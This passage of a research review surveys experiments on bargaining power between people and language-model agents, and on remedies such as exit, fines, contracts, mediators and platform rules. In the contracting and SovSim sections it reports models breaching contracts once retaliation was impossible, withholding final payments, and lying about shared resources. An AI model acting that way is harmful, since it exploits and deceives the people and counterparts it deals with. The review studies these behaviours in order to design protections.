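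The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse it. They also judged refusing a low offer equally appropriate whether it came from a model or a person. But they thought refusing a generous offer was more appropriate when it came from a model.

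This last finding seems odd because a responder who refuses the offer gives up £8. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that such an offer leaves only £2 for the person the model represents, so participants may have seen it as unfair to that person. Llama 3.2 3B did make offers like this in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games.

These ratings may not predict what people do when their own money is at stake. Niszczota and Antoniou note that people in a 2003 experiment by Alan Sanfey and colleagues reacted less strongly to low offers from a computer than from a person, but people in a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues refused low offers from an AI more often. The Osaka participants showed no overall difference. So it is not settled whether people punish machines more or less than each other.

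### Similar totals from different trades

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares 216 people with language models and Bayesian agents in a game where three players trade coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. Players take turns proposing trades, and the game ends after nine proposals.

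The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. Each started with all the values the other players might have and ruled out those that conflicted with the trades those players accepted or refused. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

| Players | Share of the best possible total gain | Usual style |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54–69% | Swap roughly equal numbers of chips |
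| GPT-4o | About the same as people | Offer more chips than they ask for, and usually find a taker |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Make similar concessions |
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they offer, and often meet refusal |

The ranges cover versions of the game with two to four colours. In the three-colour version, people reached 59% and the language models up to 62%.

Players who trade equal numbers of chips may not gain equally. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, while a blue chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 90 cents to the buyer. If they swap one green chip for one blue chip, the owner gains 30 cents and the buyer gains 40. If the blue chip were worth only 60 cents to the buyer, the owner would still gain 30 cents but the buyer would gain only 10. Players can't see each other's values, so they can check only whether the numbers of chips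 are equal.

The language models sometimes made large concessions, offering up to five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. They also tended to commit their chips too early. In the paper's example, a player values blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10 cents. The player trades nine red chips for nine blue, gaining $1.80. On the next turn, someone offers ten blue chips for ten red, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player has only one red chip left.

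Each game had either only people or only copies of one model, so GPT-4o's concessions went to other GPT-4o agents, which made concessions in return. GPT-4o would probably make most of the concessions against a Bayesian agent that never proposes a trade at a loss to itself. Both language models are from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about how current models trade.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

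In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used the same chip game to study people playing with AI help. The 243 participants played one game with each of three kinds of help, all provided by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommended a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player, who could not overrule it. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help.

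| Help available | Participants who preferred it | Group's gain compared with groups without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% preferred no help. The gains are in percentage points of the best possible total. Groups without AI had reached 53.7% of that total in the earlier experiment. Only the delegate's gain was large, and it would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10).

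People who liked the adviser often said that it helped them while leaving them in control, but that control may have cost them money. Players sent the adviser's proposed trades unchanged about 71% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that players' edits removed complicated trades that would have created large gains. The researchers deliberately didn't tell players how well the model played, so reluctance to delegate to it was reasonable.

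About half of the delegate's benefit went to players who did not use it to make offers. The published figures imply that these players were about a third of the participants, so each gained more on average than those who delegated (3.9 points against 2.2). Players who accepted an offer received more when it came from a delegate, while the player making the offer earned slightly less on average. Some of the difference could reflect who chose to delegate, since the researchers did not assign delegation at random.

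A delegate can therefore increase the total without getting its own user the best share. Here both sides had the same kind of help, so a player whose delegate gave something up could benefit from the offers of another player's delegate. A player whose opponent's agent kept more for itself could not count on getting anything back.

### When the machine controls the outcome

People sometimes give up money to punish an unfair offer, and they care how they look to others and to themselves. Both tendencies restrain a stronger bargainer.

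Concern for standing can be written as a formula, much as Fehr and Schmidt did for aversion to inequality. Niszczota and Antoniou use a simple model by Ernst Fehr and Ivo Schurtenberger in which anyone who falls short of a social norm pays a psychological cost that grows with the square of the shortfall. Applied to a dictator who gives g out of £10 when the norm is £5, the dictator's satisfaction is

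10 − g − γ(5 − g)²

for gifts up to £5, where γ measures how much the norm matters to the dictator. The best choice is g = 5 − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that is negative. With a γ of 0.25, the dictator gives £3. With a γ of 0.1 or less, the dictator gives nothing.

Machines do not reliably show either habit. GPT-5.4 refused low offers at a cost to itself, while GPT-4o accepted almost any offer. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished unfair divisions more often than people did. People punished more as a division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models tolerated a 15–15 split but punished a 16–14 split heavily, and the cost of punishing affected their decisions less than it affected people's.

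In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models refused more unfair offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust. These emotions shift human responses in the same direction. The same model may therefore hold out for an equal share in one conversation and accept less in another.

Concern for standing is even harder to rely on. Models often share money when nothing forces them to, but the amount can change with the wording of a prompt, so in effect the person on the other side can neither see nor predict γ. When GPT-5.4 explained its offers of 40, it mostly wrote about delay and the other player's reasons to accept, and rarely mentioned fairness. These explanations may not reveal what produced the offers, but an offer that depends on the other player's power to refuse could fall sharply if that power disappeared.

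Being able to refuse gives a person some protection from a profit-seeking machine, because the machine loses the deal if they refuse, whether or not fairness affects its choices. Without that option, the person depends on whatever restraint the machine's training and instructions happen to produce. Shame and anger may have no effect on the machine, and they don't fully protect against people either, since human kings took most of what their peasants had left.

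People may also resist a machine less than they would resist a person. The Osaka participants felt less anger towards GPT-5.4, and they accepted nearly all of its unequal offers when another person might receive its points. In the long prisoner's dilemma games run by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, people who knew they faced a computer increasingly cooperated with a program that was extorting them. A company could benefit by having a machine set hard terms while reminding customers that a person would lose if they refused. None of these experiments tested this with very low offers, which people might well reject regardless of who benefits.

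Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang that is closer to the case of a machine controlling supply, in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language model suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models obtained higher prices and a larger share of the surplus.

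## Rules and institutions that restrain the stronger agent

People and machines don't reliably restrain themselves when they control the outcome, so a weaker party needs protection that doesn't rely on the stronger party's goodwill. Each remedy researchers have proposed changes one of five things.

| What the remedy changes | Example | Power in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker party's exit | Choosing whom to deal with | Unequal, but with very simple learners |
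| The cost of taking | Fines and punishment | Equal |
| The ability to commit | Promises and binding contracts | Mostly equal, with one unequal test |
| The information available | Records of past conduct, checked messages | Mostly equal |
| The design of the agents | Limits on which models may take part | Unequal, but only calculated |

### Choosing whom to deal with

In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 agents of different ranks. In each round, every agent visits one other agent, and the two compete for a resource. Each can defer or be aggressive. If both defer, each earns 0.6. If only one is aggressive, it earns 1 and the other earns 0.4. If both are aggressive, the higher-ranked agent earns an amount f and the other earns nothing.

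The power parameter f runs from 0, where rank makes no difference, to 1, where the higher-ranked agent can always get the maximum payoff. When f is below 0.4, the agents learn a convention that avoids fights, such as hosts always deferring to visitors. When f is above 0.4, the top-ranked agent does better by being aggressive whatever the other agent does, so it stops following the convention and becomes a bully. Aggression earns it f instead of 0.4 if the other agent is also aggressive, and 1 instead of 0.6 if the other agent is not.

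If the simulation pairs agents at random, the number of bullies grows with f. The lowest-ranked agent loses every fight. Against an opponent that is aggressive with probability p, it therefore earns an average of 1 − p by being aggressive and 0.6 − 0.2p by deferring, so deferring is better once p exceeds one half. In the simulations, the convention collapsed at an f of about 0.7, and the top half of the population was then always aggressive while the bottom half always deferred.

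When agents could learn whom to visit, the convention survived at every level of f, and bullies never made up more than about 20% of the population. Bullies still visited others and took what they wanted, but hardly anyone visited them. Lower-ranked agents attracted more visitors and earned more than the bullies. In another version, rank depended on accumulated earnings. Bullies lost rank as visitors stayed away, then became cooperative and later rose again. In the long run, everyone earned the same.

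Exit works here because visitors can go to a better host. A visitor earns at most 0.4 from a bully but 1 from a host that defers, so avoiding the bully is worth 0.6 a round. It would be worth nothing if every host were a bully. For exit to restrain the bully, the bully must also lose something when others stay away. Neither condition holds in SovSim, where the peasants have only one pool and the king would have more to take if they abandoned it. Customers of a sole supplier could hurt it by leaving, but they would have to go without what it sells.

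It also matters which side can choose its partners. In the 2016 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, the dominant player could replace partners, who could not leave, and this made extortion more common. Foley and colleagues let every agent choose whom to visit, although hosts couldn't turn a bully away. Their agents were simple learners that played a million rounds, so the model doesn't show whether language model agents would recognise a bully and avoid it in time.

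### Making it costly to take

In the king's game, the king nets 25 cents ($1 minus 75 cents) from each additional $3 taken, so a fine of more than 25 cents per $3 makes taking anything unprofitable within a single round. If $75 remains and the king takes it all, a fine of 30 cents per $3 would total $7.50, more than the king's $6.25 gain.

This fine is far smaller than the harm. Each peasant loses $18.75 when the king takes everything, and sharing the $7.50 fine among them would return only $2.50 to each. The fine protects the peasants by deterring the king, not by compensating them. It must be higher if the king might escape it. If there is only a one-half chance that he pays, the fine has to exceed 50 cents per $3.

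SovSim's peasants have no way to impose such a fine. The program could impose it, since it already stops bosses from taking more than $30. Groups with a boss lasted longer than groups with a king. The alternative is to let the agents punish one another, which other researchers have tested among equals.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each agent also received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into its group's common pot, which grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to raise another agent's payoff by one token or lower it by three.

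| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

The two o1 models, which reason before answering, often avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. But o3-mini at its medium setting always joined it, so not all reasoning models avoid sanctions. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, while people punished 1.66 times for every reward.

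In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) measured more directly how willing models are to pay to punish others. After seeing one player treat another badly, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its ordinary counterpart (81 against 100), but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more in this game. When GPT-4o was itself the victim, it punished only 13 times in 100, which is a better guide to how it would act as a peasant.

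Punishment also has to reach the right agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding a punishment stage to a public goods game slightly lowered the agents' contributions. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, although the punishment should have encouraged contributions.

If each dollar the peasants spent on punishment took three dollars from the king, cancelling the king's $6.25 gain would cost them $2.08, or about 70 cents each. They could afford this even after the king left them only $5 each. But each peasant would rather let the others pay, and punishing the king would not restore the pool. The threat would therefore deter only a king who expected the peasants to punish anyway. A king who could also punish could retaliate against whoever paid.

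### Promises that nobody enforces

Letting the players talk takes fewer resources than fining them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested communication between agents using four small open-weight models. Pairs of agents played four ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Both players always had the same available moves and payoffs. In half of the runs, each player sent the other a non-binding, one-sentence message before every round.

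Without messages, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. With messages, they did so 18.9% of the time, and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Much of the change came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which without messages switched actions in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where cooperating was always the better choice. The messages may therefore have reduced erratic play more than they built trust.

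A king could promise restraint in a message, which could reassure peasants who would otherwise take $30 each. They could believe the promise only until the last round, when a patient king no longer has a reason to keep it. Messages also help dishonest kings, such as those in SovSim that lied about the size of the pool.

A written contract makes a promise more precise, but models still break it when nobody enforces it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers under an 11-week catering contract with alternating payments and deliveries. They supplied ready-made contracts and paired each model with a program that kept to the contract unless the model broke it. The models broke the contract first in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

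GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer. It typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. At that point the supplier has already committed and can't retaliate, so the customer is in the same position as SovSim's king in the last round. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 366 on average as a customer, compared with 344 for a program that honoured its contracts.

The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficult terms do not explain the breaches. Instructing the models not to breach first, or telling them that they would deal with each other again, reduced breach rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Either change also reduced the models' earnings, and as suppliers they then earned much less than the program that complied. The owner of an agent in a strong position therefore has a financial reason to leave such instructions out.

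### Binding contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. Six models played four social dilemmas, and the players had equal power in most of them. Under the contract rule, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did. Under the mediator rule, players could let a third party whose plan was public decide for them. The players wrote the contracts and the mediator's plans themselves and voted on which to use.

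| Added rule | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a detailed history of each partner and its past partners | 23% |
| Changing partners, with a simple history of each partner | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Binding payments | 80% |

Players still had to accept the winning contract before it took effect, and most did because it usually made everyone better off. A dominant agent will accept a contract only if it does at least as well as it would by refusing. In the king's game, whether it does depends on when the parties negotiate.

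Suppose the peasants have already taken only $15 each. If talks fail, the king takes the remaining $75, and the four earn $40 in total, $25 for the king and $5 for each peasant. If the king agrees to take nothing, they earn $90 in total. The Nash split divides the $50 surplus equally, so each of them gets $12.50 more than if talks had failed. The king ends up with $37.50 and each peasant with $17.50, which means that each peasant pays the king $6.25 to take nothing.

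The result is very different if they negotiate before anyone moves. If those talks fail, peasants who expect a selfish king take $30 each, the king takes the last $30, and everyone earns $10. If nobody takes anything, everyone earns $30. The Nash split in these early talks is therefore equal, with no payment to the king. A binding contract can preserve the pool in either case, but the peasants should sign it before they hold back.

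In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested binding contracts between unequal language model agents. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it has left. On the unequal boards, the red player can reach the goal alone, but the blue player needs help.

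Without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but they broke 32% of these promises on average. The researchers then let the players sign a contract that named the squares each would pay for, and a program made the payments automatically. On unequal boards, this raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's score.

The stronger player has little to gain from an even exchange. A player that takes the shortest route finishes with 70 points, so the stronger player can typically score 70 alone while the weaker one scores nothing. If they cover the same number of squares for each other, both can score 70, and the entire gain goes to the weaker player. A Nash split of the 140 points would divide that gain equally, giving the stronger player 105 and the weaker one 35.

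Another kind of contract let players transfer up to 20 points at the end. These contracts reflected the difference in power and could be very one-sided. In 39% of cases on unequal boards, only one player was due to receive anything, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on the contract. But if both players reach the goal by the shortest route, the 20-point limit leaves the weaker one with at least 50 points, which is less than an equal split but more than the Nash split.

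The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a contract that made payments automatically. When the contract was in ordinary language and a separate model interpreted it, the rate was only 46%. Agents with these ordinary-language contracts made fewer further trades, often because they wrongly thought the contract already covered what they needed. Wyse and colleagues used six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly with one run per board. The models that Sajja and colleagues tested are newer and may exploit a strong position more fully.

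### Records of past conduct and checked messages

Knowing how a partner has treated others might help a weaker agent, but in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, reputation helped much less than contracts did. A more detailed history also produced less cooperation than a simple one. The players couldn't choose their partners, so they could respond to a bad record only by defecting. A record is even less useful to a peasant in SovSim, where societies of o4-mini agents collapsed almost at once even though the model reliably recognised false statements about the pool.

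A negotiation protocol can check information before that information does harm. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) built a software layer that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other agent receives it. Existing standards for communication between agents cover how messages travel but not whether an offer makes sense. The researchers compared open conversation, a fixed protocol of alternating offers, and the same protocol with checking, using two models and 30 trials per condition.

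Both models reached agreement every time with the fixed protocol, but they had already done so in about 97% and 93% of open conversations, so the rates could not rise much. Checking also made the outcomes more consistent.

In a separate test, the agents bid in an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders in such an auction can do no better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. If it is worth $50, bidding less risks losing it to a rival who bids under $50 and does not reduce the price if the bidder wins, while bidding more risks paying over $50. One model bid its exact value in every trial. The other did so in 3.3% of trials, although it usually came close. The item still always went to the agent that valued it most.

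A third task, dividing goods among three agents, succeeded only 4.2% of the time. This is a concern for the king's game, which has four players.

Checking is most useful against dishonesty and simple mistakes. A checking layer with access to the true size of the pool could block a king's false announcement, and one with access to each agent's limits could stop a weak model from selling below cost. But it can't reject an offer just because the offer is unequal. Offering $1 out of $100 is a valid move in the ultimatum game, and a protocol would need an explicit minimum share to prevent it.

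### Choosing the agents before they meet

Rules can also apply earlier, when people decide which agents to send. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this decision as a separate game. In their example, two companies each choose a strong or a cheap model to negotiate a contract. The second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which improves the deal but shifts bargaining power towards that company.

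| Rule | First company's payoff | Second company's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is allowed | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| The tool is banned | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both companies choose the cheap model in either case. Banning the tool increases the total, but the second company loses 0.05, so it would refuse a voluntary ban. The first company could pay it 0.10 to agree, and both would still gain. A platform that controlled access to the tool could impose the ban without paying anyone.

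Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to existing data on negotiations between 13 language models. They calculated which models two self-interested users would choose and how much the users would gain in total. Restricting both users to a selected list of Google's models raised their combined gain by about 11%. The list had to exclude one older Google model, because including it could lead the users to choose a worse pair of models than they would without any restriction. In another scheme, the platform recommended pairs of models and gave users vouchers if both followed the recommendation. Vouchers worth a tenth of the original combined gain raised that gain by about 30%.

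These results are calculated from average payoffs, and no platform tried either scheme. Both are meant to increase the total payoff, which may not help the weaker side, although Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could aim for equality instead. Limiting everyone to one company's models would also give that company a new source of control.

Owners could instead train their agents to reciprocate, as Piche and colleagues did, but the owner of a dominant agent has the least reason to do this.

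### Refusal and capture

Contracts, mediators and voluntary bans all need the dominant agent's consent. An agent that already has what it wants can easily refuse, so the most useful remedies leave it worse off if it does. A mediator could do this for the peasants because they move first. It would announce that if the king refuses to join, the mediator will take $30 for each peasant, leaving the king with $10 at most. If the king joins, the mediator will take nothing for anyone, and all four will earn $30.

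The threat is believable because taking $30 is also the peasants' best reply to a king who is about to seize the pool. But it works only if all the peasants delegate. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when doing so would have benefited them. The threat would also fail against a king who could limit how much the peasants took.

A dominant agent may accept a rule and then shape it to its own advantage. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which studies commitments that software can enforce, warns that an agreement can be enforceable and still fail to capture what the two sides meant. For example, a contract for a trip could cover both the flight and the hotel but leave out the condition that the dates must match. A negotiator could also propose clauses that are consistent with the rest of the contract but unexpectedly favour its own side. The paper suggests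 that a separate agent explain the clauses in plain language and search for harmful results that the contract would allow. This would help a weak negotiator most, provided the stronger party doesn't supply that agent.

The party that applies the rules can also exploit them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites work by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li on auctioneers who take advantage of what they learn from the bids. In the auction described above, the winner should pay the second-highest bid. Suppose the bids are $50 and $40. If only the auctioneer sees them, he or she could invent a rival bid of $49 and collect $9 more. A company that both sells goods and checks the messages of its buyers' agents would have a similar opportunity, because it could learn the most that each buyer would pay.

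An independent enforcer avoids this conflict, but it has to be willing to act, unlike the management in Vending-Bench Arena. A market operator could do more, such as cancel sales whose terms dictate a rival's retail prices, or fine the seller. Agents that need the market to trade can't refuse such rules. But the operator then controls what all of them can earn, so they will need some protection from it, such as another market they can move to.
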